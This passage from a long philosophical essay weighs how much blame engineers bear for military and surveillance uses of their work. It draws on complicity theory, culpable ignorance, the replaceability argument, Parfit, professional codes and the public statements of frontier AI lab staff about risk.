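The cases also fit the idea that engineers object when they can see how their work will be used. The insurance engineer could see the harm directly in his instructions. Occasionally, engineers inferred the use from much less information. One was improving a telecommunications device when a manager mentioned that the main client was AT&T. From what the device did, he and his colleagues concluded that its main purpose was tracking by the National Security Agency, the American agency that intercepts communications. Selling through a reseller did not hide this use from people who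 understood the device well and were willing to guess. But the product was already in operation, so the engineer felt he had no power to change it and did as little work as he could.

### War as basic research

University researchers seem especially unlikely to forget that they are working for the military, because the military tells them in writing what it wants. For *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) collected 7,187 documents from 2007 to 2023 in which the US Defense Department invited academics to apply for funding. They used software to search and sort the documents, then read a selection closely.

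Many academics who would refuse to work on weapons consider it acceptable to take military money for "basic" research, which scientists conduct without a particular application in mind. In its 2024 call, one fellowship program uses bold type to request "blue sky" research, then requires that it serve "long-term national security needs". According to another call, about sensing the landscape with lasers, the results could help to aim artillery. A third call offers basic-research money for an "Internet of Battlefield Things".

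Several calls describe problems that would fascinate a scientist even if they had no military use. One from 2009 is about how computers might imitate primates, whose eyes pick out fine detail while still taking in the wider scene. A 2019 call describes octopuses as efficient learners and contrasts them with machines, which rely on brute force. In 2010 the department's research agency, DARPA, wanted software that could identify simple actions, such as a person leaving a building. Although the agency planned to use it for surveillance, in cameras on unmanned vehicles, the tracking engineer would have recognised the technical problem immediately and probably enjoyed it.

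Widder and his co-authors argue that the label "basic" shields researchers from moral questions about war. It offers little protection to a professor who applies for the funding, since the call for proposals states the military purpose and favors work that serves it. But a doctoral student who joins the laboratory later to study octopuses may never read the call. Universities can also avoid these questions by defining weapons research narrowly. Carnegie Mellon, which gets 42 per cent of its research funding from the Defense Department, counted an autonomous tactical vehicle called "Crusher" as non-weapons research because the university had not mounted any weapons on it.

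The documents are evidence of what the department hoped to buy, but contain nothing about what the researchers thought. The study is openly critical of military funding. Its acknowledgements thank Carnegie Mellon, with some irony, for the "enthusiastic institutional support for the military" that inspired the paper. One of the three authors adds that military money partly supports his own work.

### Clarifai's covered doors

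The American startup Clarifai, which Liz O'Sullivan left over its military work, shows how a company can hide a customer from its own staff, although the people involved disagree about how much it hid. Clarifai sold image-recognition software that websites used to detect nudity and doctors used to spot disease. Bloomberg's *How One AI Startup Decided to Embrace Military Work, Despite Controversy* reports that staff once discussed whether to work for pornographers or the military, and that the company decided against both. Its founder and chief executive, Matt Zeiler, says he never ruled out military work. In the summer of 2017, the Defense Department hired Clarifai for Project Maven, in a deal much larger than any it had with commercial clients.

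About ten people worked on the project, at first in a windowless room with its glass doors covered. Zeiler offered them financial incentives and warned them they might have to work through holidays. Three former employees told Bloomberg that he did not fully explain the project at first, even to those working directly on it. In KQED's *When Technology Can Be Used to Build Weapons*, one project member says many in the room were not entirely clear what the technology was for. Zeiler replies that he briefed everybody before they wrote "a single line of code".

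Both accounts could be roughly true. Clarifai's *Why We're Part of Project Maven* (2018), Zeiler's public defence, says the company told every team member the nature of the work and described the project to other staff as "a government initiative". Somebody who knows the government wants software to recognise objects in aerial video may still not know whether anyone plans to bomb those objects. The code would have revealed little about its intended use, because Clarifai used the same version of its technology that any other business could buy.

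Information came out gradually over the following months, partly through an email to the project team that briefly mentioned Maven. In June 2018 an employee, Amy Liu, made the work public in an interview with Wired, and Zeiler published his defence. By his account, two people asked to leave the project and he reassigned them.

O'Sullivan did not work in the covered room. Part of her job was explaining the product to customers, and she used to walk past the room and wonder what was going on inside. In January 2019 she wrote to Zeiler and the whole staff to ask whether the company would tell them "who we're selling our stuff to" and whether it would check how customers used it. Zeiler's answer about autonomous weapons at a staff meeting a week later led her to resign.

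Secrecy can explain why Clarifai's staff did not object in the first months, but not why so many stayed after June 2018, when the contract was public knowledge. By then the staff knew about the military work and disagreed about war. Former employees said that many were comfortable with Maven, and Zeiler argued that more accurate weapons would save the lives of soldiers and civilians.

### Uses that developers could have foreseen

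Trusilo and Danks (2024), in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, argue that developers who intend no military use and have no military customer are still morally responsible for reasonably foreseeable uses of their systems, even uses they never thought about. A man who throws a rock at somebody's head can't escape blame by refusing to consider where it will land. But if a machine he has no idea exists kills a stranger whenever he takes ten breaths in exactly 50.17 seconds, he is not to blame for breathing.

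This rule supplies much of the moral premise that step 5 lacks, because it separates excusable ignorance from blameworthy ignorance. Trusilo and Danks then claim that almost any civilian AI system could help somebody fight, and that developers know it. They describe a demonstration in which the defence contractor Palantir built a battlefield assistant on an open-source language model from EleutherAI, and they found no evidence that the model was designed for war. Developers at the largest companies hardly need to predict military use. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026) lists Meta, xAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI among those with defence contracts.

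The rule covers too much. If nearly every AI system has a foreseeable military use, then the author of a translation program is responsible for war in the same way as the tracking engineer. Trusilo and Danks say that people do not blame a hammer manufacturer for what buyers do with hammers. But anybody can foresee that someone will eventually hit a person with a hammer, so the two cases must differ in something other than foreseeability, such as how much harm the tool makes possible or how easily its maker could prevent it.

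Developers of general-purpose models can also foresee a kind of use easily, but almost never a particular one. The tracking engineer could have guessed that some police force would want the software, but nobody could have guessed which ministry would use it or at which demonstrations. Such a vague prediction seems enough to oblige a developer to ask questions and take precautions, but it is harder to say how much blame it justifies afterwards.

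Trusilo and Danks accept that developers can reduce their responsibility by taking precautions, and they suggest three. Companies could compare how well students and experienced commanders plan an attack with the system's help, to learn how much it adds to a novice's abilities. They could put a hidden watermark in the model itself so that investigators could trace it, and they could monitor and report military uses. The watermark helps only if investigators can get hold of the model, and Trusilo and Danks knew of no such watermark. A company can cut off a customer who uses its model over the internet, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, such as EleutherAI's.

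All three precautions also take a whole company, so the engineer who handles pillars and coats could not arrange any of them alone. Small teams can sometimes take precautions of their own. One engineer told Widder and Nafus that his team had supplied tools for detecting whether a picture contained a face, but had removed the parts that would have made it too easy to identify the person. He admitted that anyone could still train a model to do that, but they would have to do more of the work themselves.

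## What an individual engineer is responsible for

One engineer can ask who a company's customers are and can refuse the work, but can't organise a watermarking scheme or monitor those customers. How much blame an engineer deserves for neither asking nor refusing depends mostly on what they knew or could easily have learned. Philosophers disagree most about people who never thought to ask, and these are the people critics of curious engineers have in mind.

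### Three engineers with the same job

Suppose three engineers do identical work on software that tracks people from camera to camera. The first has read the interior ministry's order, which mentions demonstrations. The second hasn't read it, but the sales director would show it to anyone who asked. The third works with a reseller that lies about its customers and, if asked, would say the software was for shopping centres.

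The ministry commits the wrong, and the engineers at most contribute to it. Philosophers call this kind of responsibility complicity. In *Complicitous Accountability*, Kutz (2000) holds that anyone who intentionally takes part in a collective wrong is accountable for it in some form. He rejects the common assumptions that people are responsible only for harms they made a difference to, and only for harms they could control. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* points out that each member of a harmful group can often truthfully say they neither made a difference nor had control, so under these assumptions nobody would be responsible.

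Kutz's main example is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945. The city would still have burned if any one of the thousands of airmen had stayed at home. Kutz holds them accountable because each intentionally did his part in a joint action, so each could say "we did it" even if none could say "I did it". He may not have needed to concede that last point, because an airman whose bombs were superfluous still dropped bombs that set houses on fire, and so helped cause the fire even though it would have happened without him.

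Pauer-Studer's *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* discusses two of Kutz's cases about technical work. In one, an engineer designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some of the modules go into land mines. Kutz counts him as complicit, even if he doubts the company's aims, because he keeps working with it. In the other, a pacifist named Miriam works in a university laboratory on technology that the Defense Department funds and will probably use in weapons. She says she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work there makes sense only as part of the department's project.

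The engineer who has read the ministry's order is in much the same position as the designer of the control modules. Kutz's reply to Miriam works less well against the other two engineers. Tracking software makes sense as a product for shopping centres, so they can believe that is what they are building without deceiving themselves.

Pauer-Studer objects that Kutz relies too much on psychology, since some people deceive themselves so well that they could repeat Miriam's excuse forever without strain. She asks instead whether people can coherently describe their job as harmless, given the rules and purposes of the organisation they work for. Her own example is Konrad Morgen, a judge in the SS. Fritz Sander also fails her test, because he called himself an engineer helping Germany win the war while he designed a furnace for murdered civilians. The engineer whom the reseller deceived passes,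 at least until the deception is discovered.

Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin pay more attention to causes. In *On complicity and compromise* (2017), they define complicity as a secondary contribution to a wrong that someone else commits. People who commit the wrong together are co-principals, and each bears full responsibility. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of their theory, applies it to engineers. A researcher who improves a face-recognition algorithm contributes to later harm but may not deserve blame. Consultants who customise and install a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people are co-principals.

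The summary gives a formula for blame:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility depends on how freely people acted and on whether they knew that they were contributing and that the result was wrong. Badness is how bad the main wrong was. Contribution depends on how central their part was, how close it came to the harm, how easily they could have undone it, and whether they helped plan the wrong. Responsibility multiplies both halves of the formula, so a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint gets no blame, because the teller did not act freely.

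For example, on a scale from 0 to 1, the engineer who has read the order might score 0.9 for responsibility, 0.8 for badness and 0.2 for contribution, since two other companies stand between the engineer and the ministry. If this engineer has no wish to see protesters followed, the blame is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.2, or about 0.14. If the engineer half agrees with the ministry that somebody should keep an eye on these people, a shared purpose of 0.5 adds 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45, and roughly quadruples the blame. The numbers are arbitrary, but they show that agreeing with the wrongdoer can add a lot of blame even for someone who contributes little. The second half of the formula oddly leaves out badness, so, taken literally, it adds as much blame for sharing a petty thief's purpose as for sharing a murderer's.

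An engineer whose boss threatens dismissal is still complicit, but is less responsible because they act less freely. *The the (unspoken of) responsibility of engineers*, a blog essay, largely rejects this excuse. It argues that a senior software engineer has savings and portable skills, and so is freer to refuse than a warehouse worker or a migrant cleaner. That is fair to many senior engineers, but not to those who would have to leave the country if they lost their jobs.

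By this formula, someone who knew nothing bears no blame unless they should have known, a case Lepora and Goodin's definition also covers. The formula rightly excuses the engineer whom the reseller deceived, but it does not excuse the engineer who never walked down the corridor.

### When ignorance is a fault

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) uses the example of John, who works at a fitness centre and presses what he thinks is a light switch. It starts a treadmill, and Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks her arm. John's ignorance would normally excuse him, but he may be to blame if he threw away the instruction booklet without reading it. The philosopher Holly Smith calls an earlier lapse that causes later ignorance a "benighting act". For the engineer near the sales office, the benighting act would be failing to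 ask.

In *Culpable Ignorance*, Smith (1983) considers whether ignorance that is a person's own fault is no excuse, a partial excuse or a full excuse. If it is a full excuse, the engineer is to blame for not asking but not for anything the ministry did afterwards. One argument for this view compares two equally careless engineers, one whose software went to a shopping centre and one whose software went to the ministry. Blaming the second engineer more would mean blaming that engineer for bad luck. Smith originally concluded that the two stricter positions could be defended only by accepting that luck affects blame, and she now thinks there is no good argument for them.

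It is also unclear whether the engineer is to blame even for not asking who the system is for. If people are responsible only for what they do knowingly, the engineer is to blame only if they knew at the time that they should ask. If they didn't know, critics have to look further back for the cause of that ignorance, until they find something the engineer did while believing it was wrong. Philosophers such as Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen accept this argument and conclude that much everyday blame is unjustified. They would not blame an engineer who loved the problem and never thought they ought to ask who it was for.

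Most philosophers think something has gone wrong here. William FitzPatrick holds that people can be to blame for ignorance that comes from their own intellectual vices, provided that others could reasonably have expected better of them. These vices include arrogance, laziness and incuriosity. Even a curious engineer can be incurious about some things, since someone can be fascinated by pillars and coats and have no interest in customers. Neil Levy objects that people who don't see their vices as vices have no reason, from their own point of view, to correct them.

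Other philosophers look at what ignorance reveals about a person's concern for others. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2020) describes a view on which people are culpable whenever their ignorance is due to a lack of moral concern. This view counts against an engineer who only asks who the customer is when a bonus depends on it, but an engineer who asks about nothing except the code is harder to judge.

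The philosopher George Sher describes the case closest to absorption in a technical problem. Alessandra drives to school to collect her children on a hot day and leaves the family dog in the van, because the pick-up never takes long. This time she gets caught up in a quarrel about misbehaviour and punishment that takes hours to sort out, and she forgets the dog. She returns to find it unconscious. She bears the dog no ill will, and leaving it for a few minutes was not obviously wrong, but Sher thinks she is to blame because she could and should have remembered it.

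Feynman at Los Alamos was rather like Alessandra. He had joined because of Germany, but when Germany surrendered he was too busy to remember that. The tracking engineer has a better excuse than Alessandra, because nobody had ever mentioned the ministry. But the engineer had eighteen months to wonder what the work was for, while Alessandra's lapse lasted an afternoon.

A duty to ask also needs limits, since nobody can investigate everything. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a duty to question all one's beliefs would be poor advice, while a duty to reflect "to some reasonable degree" is too vague to help. A workable rule would be that engineers must ask more persistently when the possible harm is serious and the answer is easy to get. Following someone through a city without their knowledge is an obvious risk, and the engineer down the corridor could have asked the sales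 director, whose office is a minute away. Under this rule, that engineer is at fault, though less than the one who read the order and carried on.

### Absorption and avoidance

Now suppose the same engineer has begun to suspect something and takes a longer route to the coffee machine to avoid the sales office. Even Zimmerman and Rosen could blame this engineer, who may well know that it is wrong to avoid finding out.

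*A framework for blaming willful ignorance* (Kirfel, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2025) reviews experiments on how ordinary people judge such cases. People place more blame on someone who avoids learning the truth than on someone who simply doesn't know it, but less than on someone who does. They seem to assume that the avoider already had some idea of the truth, would have gone ahead anyway, and cares little about others. In one study, participants thought that a chief executive who had chosen not to learn about a product's harms would have been more likely to launch it even with full information. When the researchers told participants what he would have done, his choice to stay ignorant affected their blame less. People also blamed avoiders less when the information was hard to get.

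These experiments measure opinion, which can be wrong, but it does seem to matter what the engineer would have done with the answer. People who avoid an answer usually do so to continue something they suspect they should stop. The tracking engineer was too absorbed to ask, but would have refused the work if somebody had explained it at the start, so failing to ask out of absorption is a lesser fault than avoiding the answer.

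Absorption is the lesser fault, but it can do as much damage as avoidance, because an absorbed engineer doesn't feel the unease that might eventually make an avoider open the folder. Absorption also stops being an excuse once somebody explains how the work will be used, so it doesn't excuse an engineer who hears about the ministry and returns happily to the pillars.

### What one resignation changes

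Engineers who do know what their work is for often make the replaceability argument, which is that somebody else would do the work if they refused. MacAskill's *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013) developed this argument first for good work. In its example, a graduate named Sophie saves ten lives a week as a charity worker, but the person who would otherwise have had her job would have saved nine, so her real contribution is one life a week.

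MacAskill then applied the same reasoning to work that may do harm. If Sophie takes an engineering job at a petrochemical company, and her replacement would have caused just as much pollution, she has made nobody worse off, and she can do some good by donating part of her high salary. He classed the arms industry with petrochemicals as "morally controversial", and declined to defend "reprehensible" careers such as hit man or concentration camp guard. But a job can go from controversial to reprehensible while someone holds it. In 1939 Kurt Prüfer was selling ovens to cremate people who had died at Buchenwald, and four years later he was selling them to cremate people whom the SS had gassed.

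The argument is right that what matters to the victims is the difference a person makes. But people often assume this difference is zero without working it out. Suppose the tracking project needs fifty people and would take 24 months. One engineer resigns, the company needs time to find and train a successor, and the project takes 25 months. The ministry uses the system until a court bans it, on a date that doesn't depend on when the software was ready. The ministry would have used the system for 36 months if the engineer had stayed, but uses it for 35 because the engineer resigned.

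The ministry has 36 months of surveillance if the engineer stays and 35 if the engineer leaves, so the effect of staying is one month. If the police follow 200 people home each month, that month means 200 people followed home. "They would have built it anyway" wrongly suggests that staying has no effect. Dividing the 36 months equally among fifty people is also wrong, because it gives each of them only 0.72 months, or 144 people followed home.

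The equal share isn't even a rough guide to the effect of one resignation. If the court took ten years to act, each person's share would rise to 2.4 months, but the effect of one resignation would still be one month. *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) shows why dividing the total equally gives the wrong answer. Four people standing on a platform can raise a lift and save a hundred trapped miners. A fifth person can join them or go elsewhere and save ten other people. If the fifth joins, each of the five gets credit for twenty lives, which sounds better than ten, but the fifth wasn't needed and the ten other people die. Parfit concludes that we should compare what happens if we act with what happens if we don't.

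By the same comparison, one person's effect can be very large. In another of Parfit's cases, all four people are needed to save a hundred lives, so each person's effect is a hundred lives rather than an equal share of twenty-five. If the tracking project would fail without the one engineer who understands pillars, that engineer's effect is the full 36 months.

The example is still too simple in some ways. If the ministry planned to use the system for exactly three years, whenever it arrived, a resignation would postpone the harm without reducing it. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, adds that replacements have to come from somewhere. If the new engineer leaves a hearing aid company, that company then has a vacancy to fill. If the new engineer comes from a rival surveillance company, the resignation may delay two harmful projects. The effect of resigning also depends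 on what the first engineer does next.

MacAskill and Todd helped found the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which popularised the replaceability argument but later gave it less weight. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) warns that anyone who uses the argument to claim a low impact needs a much more detailed analysis. It also says that people who fit a job well are probably not especially replaceable. This makes the argument harder for curious engineers to use, since someone who keeps thinking about a problem outside work for months is probably harder to replace than a colleague who doesn't.

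### When nobody would notice the difference

If equally good engineers are waiting to take the job, a resignation might not delay the project at all. By Parfit's comparison, the engineer who stays would then harm nobody, but Parfit argues that an act which harms nobody by itself can still be wrong if it belongs to a group of acts that together do harm. For example, if two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him, neither shooter made a difference, but it would be absurd to say that neither did wrong.

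Parfit's best-known example begins with a thousand torturers, each with one victim. Each torturer turns the switch on a machine a thousand times. The victim can't feel the effect of any single turn, but by the end the pain is severe. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer exactly as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain perceptibly worse. Parfit calls them the Harmless Torturers and says that each acts just as wrongly as before.

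Some of Parfit's reasons are disputable. Shrader-Frechette (1987) agrees that we shouldn't ignore tiny harms to large numbers of people, such as those that followed the Chernobyl explosion and the Bhopal gas leak, but finds his three main arguments "highly questionable". One difficulty is whether pain can get worse by an amount too small to feel. The tracking engineer's case doesn't raise that question, because a protester whom the police follow home is certainly harmed, so it depends only on the claim about acts that do harm together.

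The torturers also know what the buttons do. Parfit's principle applies to people who know the relevant facts and believe that enough others will join in. By this principle, the engineer who has read the ministry's order acts wrongly even if the delay is zero, but the principle gives no grounds for condemning the engineer whom the reseller deceived.

Parfit's definition of the group can also excuse the engineers. He defines it as the smallest set of people who could have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. He needs a rule like this to exclude bystanders such as Fred Astaire. But if a minister could have cancelled the surveillance alone, then, taking the rule literally, only the minister is to blame, and fifty replaceable engineers are not. Kutz handles this better because he holds engineers accountable if they knowingly did their part, regardless of who else could have stopped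 the surveillance.

An engineer who knows how a system will be used is therefore still to blame, even if the outcome would be the same without them. They have one less reason to leave, because resigning will not protect any protesters, but they still have a reason not to take part in the harm. Joseph Rotblat, for example, left Los Alamos without expecting his departure to affect the bomb.

Real engineers can rarely be sure that resigning would cause no delay. Parfit warns against ignoring small chances when the stakes are high, because a nuclear engineer who ignored every one-in-a-million risk would eventually cause a catastrophe. In the tracking example, a one-in-36 chance that the resignation would end the project is worth as much, on average, as a certain delay of one month.

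### Tools, foresight, defence and staying inside

The ministry is more to blame than anyone who wrote code, but that doesn't reduce the engineers' own responsibility. Many engineers say that tools are neutral and users decide what to do with them, and the same program can indeed find a lost child or a protester. But if a shopkeeper sells a knife to a man who has just announced that he will stab his neighbour, the shopkeeper is partly responsible for the stabbing, even though knives also have harmless uses.

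Some tools also have judgements about people built into them. *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (Radeljić, 2026) argues that the AI systems Israel has reportedly used to choose targets are not neutral, because they sort people into threats and acceptable losses. The article is one-sided, and its list of systems even includes Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets. Israel rejects the accusation of genocide. But the article's narrower point about neutrality is sound, because somebody has to decide what makes a person a target, and a programmer who turns that decision into a score has helped make the decision.

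Others say that engineers can't foresee or control how people will use their work. This fully excuses the engineer whom the reseller deceived. For everyone else, whether the excuse holds depends on how exact the foresight has to be. Some philosophers think that to be responsible, a person must have expected the particular kind of harm that occurred, while others think it is enough to have expected that somebody might get hurt. Trusilo and Danks require only reasonable foresight, but they apply it mainly to companies, which have more ways of finding out. An engineer who can't control what the ministry does can still ask how it will use the work, and decide whether to carry on after hearing the answer.

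The argument from legitimate defence is stronger than either of these. If a country may defend itself against invasion, people may make the weapons it needs to do so. Ukrainian engineers who built drones after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 were protecting their neighbours. An engineer with a rare skill who refuses to work on air defence only because weapons are unpleasant may be failing people who need protection. Anyone who calls all military engineers little Eichmanns has to explain why those people should go undefended.

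But this argument depends on how the weapon will be used, so it can't justify failing to ask about the use. It supports building particular weapons for particular users, and the users or their purposes can change after the engineer has started work. Germany's defeat removed the original reason for building the atomic bomb. Governments also resell equipment and use it against their own citizens.

Finally, an engineer may stay to reduce the harm. A review of Lepora and Goodin's 2013 book *On Complicity and Compromise* recounts how a young soldier in a war-torn country asked Lepora whether he should use condoms when committing rape. She said yes, and afterwards wondered whether this made her complicit. Oskar Schindler contributed to the Nazi war effort and used his position to save Jews. Lepora and Goodin conclude that complicity can be "the best thing to do in a bad situation", though people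 who choose it still have to justify their choice.

In the blog post *Good people refuse to do bad things*, software engineer Antonin (2026) replies bluntly to people who claim they can change things from the inside: "then show me what you changed". This is a good test, though a harsh one for somebody who started last month. Schindler could point to the people he had saved. The researcher who persuaded his managers to build a system that only compared two faces, and could not identify strangers, could point to that restriction. The test works just as well on engineers who say that a worse person would replace them. They should be able to name something they have refused to do that the worse person would have done.

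### What the codes require and what engineers feel

The main professional codes are stricter than many of these defences. Under the 2018 code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), computing professionals should avoid harm, starting with careful thought about everyone a decision might affect. They must report signs of risk, and may need to blow the whistle if their leaders do nothing. The IEEE, the largest association of electrical and electronic engineers, puts the safety, health and welfare of the public first and asks members to disclose dangers promptly. The American National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) has the same first rule. Under its code, an engineer whose judgement is overruled in a way that endangers life or property must notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority.

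None of these codes explicitly requires an engineer to find out who the final customer is. The ACM's comes closest, because engineers cannot think carefully about the people affected without some idea of who they are. Failing to ask therefore looks like a breach of duty for ACM members. The NSPE's rule about overruled judgement fits a bridge that might collapse much better than surveillance software that works perfectly. It also helps only engineers who have already noticed the danger.

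Many developers never join these associations, and knowing a code of ethics may not change what they do. In 2018 Andrew McNamara and colleagues gave 63 students and 105 professional developers a set of ethical dilemmas. Those who had seen the ACM code answered much like those who hadn't.

Engineers often feel responsible for less than the codes require. For *Engineering Privacy by Design*, Bednar, Spiekermann and Langheinrich (2019) interviewed six senior engineers at leading companies and research institutions, and found that they often felt neither responsible for users' privacy nor in control of it. The paper also describes a 2003 study in which engineers said that privacy was "not yet necessary" for a prototype, or that it was not one of the deliverables, but it cites other research that found an "ethic of care" for users among app developers.

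Ivan Szekely surveyed 1,076 information technology professionals in Hungary and the Netherlands. Most said they would speak up if they disagreed with a decision about privacy, and most said they would then carry it out anyway. These people had noticed the problem and formed a view of it, but they didn't believe the decision was theirs.

Engineers may also define harm narrowly. The developers in *Implementing Ethics in AI* (2019) counted only physical harm and thought none of their systems could cause it. Yet they handled sensitive data and took care to keep it secure. Vakkuri and colleagues found that developers usually thought of responsibility in terms of money, customers and the law. The exception was a developer of medical software, who felt directly responsible for the well-being of some of his users.

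Engineers seem to understand the product they are working on more often than the argument about hidden use might suggest. In *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), a survey of software developers, about 76 per cent said they understood, always or most of the time, how their code fitted into the product, and only 9 per cent said they rarely or never did. But just a third said it was always clear how their code affected the product's users. That question did not cover people who never use the software, such as the protesters in the tracking example.

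## Whether the description fits frontier AI labs

Staff at frontier AI labs, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, talk a lot about people who may never use their products, because many of them believe those products could kill everyone. The charge of thoughtlessness therefore fits them poorly. The claim that curiosity drives them is stronger, since a few of the field's most prominent researchers have admitted that it does.

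### Too sweet to resist

Geoffrey Hinton won a Nobel Prize for helping develop the neural networks behind modern AI. In 2015, at the Royal Society in London, he talked to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had warned that machines much cleverer than people might escape human control. *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (The New Yorker, 2015) recounts that Hinton thought such machines were decades away and expected governments to use them to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why he did the research if he believed that. Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that he found the prospect of discovery too sweet.

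Hinton's answer is an unusually clear statement of step 1 of the "little Eichmann" argument, that the main motive is the problem itself. But it fits step 2 less well, because he hadn't lost sight of how the technology would be used. He expected a terrible use and carried on anyway. Distance probably helped, since a harm that is decades away is easier to set aside than one due next year. He was also giving a quick answer to an uncomfortable question, so it can't be taken as a full account of his motives.

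Hinton left Google in May 2023. He told The New York Times (2023) that a part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't. He had stopped quoting Oppenheimer on "technically sweet" ideas. He no longer believed that the danger was thirty to fifty years away, and he wanted companies not to scale the technology up further until they knew whether they could control it. Fortune (2023) reported that he left to speak freely and that he still thought Google had behaved responsibly.

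Like Hans Bethe at the start of the Korean War, Hinton changed his mind when his circumstances changed, though he presumably still found the subject just as interesting. Curiosity seems to have been enough reason for him to do the work only while the danger looked remote.

Other leaders have said things that sound like curiosity but may not be. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible". The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares this to a remark of Oppenheimer's about scientific discovery, but reads it mainly as a claim that someone else would do it anyway. Elon Musk, who started his own AI company after years of warning about the technology, concluded in 2025 that it was coming with or without him. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky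 and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes him as saying that even if AI turned out badly, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen", which expresses a wish to watch the result rather than to solve the technical problem.

### An argument about Eichmann

Soares is the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the danger from advanced AI. In 2025 he published an essay urging people who fear AI to say so plainly, as if their fear were sensible rather than shameful. In the comments, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller went further, calling on people to denounce everyone in the industry as evil and to offer them a way back if they blew the whistle on their employers. He thought high pay led lab staff to ignore their qualms. Another commenter objected that calling people evil makes gradual change harder, whereas calling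 their work evil leaves them room to change.

One participant in the discussion had understood Eichmann to be a boring man much like anybody else. Said Achmiz replied that historians no longer accept this picture. He also quoted a summary of Arendt's idea that included the phrase "careerism without moral evaluation of the consequences of one's work", and hinted that this should sound familiar.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, understood the implied comparison and called it disgusting. Much of his extended family had died in the Holocaust. Barak works on alignment, research on getting AI systems to do what people intend, and he said he had chosen it because he took the risk seriously. He was happy to talk to people who disagreed with him, but not to people who compared him to Nazis. Achmiz then made the accusation openly, writing that the phrase perfectly described many people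 at frontier labs. Achmiz, who is also Jewish, thought it irresponsible to refuse to learn any lesson from the Holocaust that might apply to one's own behaviour.

Achmiz was right that Eichmann was no mere careerist, but this weakened his accusation, because he was using Eichmann's case to accuse other people of mere careerism. The accusation could still be true of some lab staff, but he offered no evidence about any of them. It doesn't fit Barak, who had considered the consequences and picked his job because of them, though he may have judged them badly. Another participant, who believed that lab staff were contributing to the worst atrocity in history, said he still respected those who treated their position as a momentous responsibility.

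Achmiz had complained about ambition and Miller about pay. The accusation of loving the work too much came from a commenter who agreed that Eichmann was a poor choice and suggested Edward Teller and Thomas Midgley instead. The commenter named Teller for his fascination with the hydrogen bomb. Midgley, who worked for General Motors, discovered in 1921 that adding a lead compound to petrol stopped engines from knocking. In 1924, after workers making the compound had died of lead poisoning, he washed his hands in it in front of reporters to show that it was safe, although he had already needed a long rest to recover from lead poisoning himself.

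Midgley is a good comparison for a developer who insists there is no danger. *Making Sense of the Death Race* also cites him as one of several scientists who fooled themselves about something harmful, but it concedes that the AI labs are a harder case because many of their leaders admit the danger. Teller is a closer match for the labs because he knew what he was building, loved the problem, and feared what a rival would do with the solution.

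### What the staff say

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. He had spent three years working on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous quantities of text. It is a large part of what makes models more capable, so Coxon was much closer than Barak to the engineer the argument describes. He announced his resignation in seven posts on X, which had 169 million views within days, according to the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives".

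Coxon also compared the staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns*, quotes him as saying that people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said people at Anthropic understand the risks well but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they think no rival would be as responsible. If he is right, Arendt's word "thoughtless" might suit part of OpenAI but would not suit Anthropic. He is only one witness, though, and the OpenAI staff who have spoken in public don't sound thoughtless.

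Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) also quotes him admitting that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than any human. Hubinger thought the company was trying its best.

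Samuel Marks, who runs another safety team there, wrote that more senior developers tend to be more worried, and that many staff "desperately want to slow down". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, then published a plan to keep building. paddo concluded that Amodei and Coxon had never really disagreed about the facts.

Such worries were widespread before Coxon resigned. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers that Nolan cites, the typical respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad at 5 per cent. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI development might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the American government to support an international effort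 to create the means of slowing AI development. By September the statement had more than 1,300 signatures, including those of Barak, Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

Several signatories explained why they had signed. Leo Gao of OpenAI warned of a race towards an "intelligence explosion", in which AI becomes so good at building better AI that progress accelerates out of control, like a nuclear chain reaction. His colleague Geoff Penington wrote that he used to wish it were easier to find big improvements in training, but "right now I kind of wish it was harder". Step 2 of the argument predicts the opposite, that someone who looks for such improvements will think about the next one and forget their combined effect.

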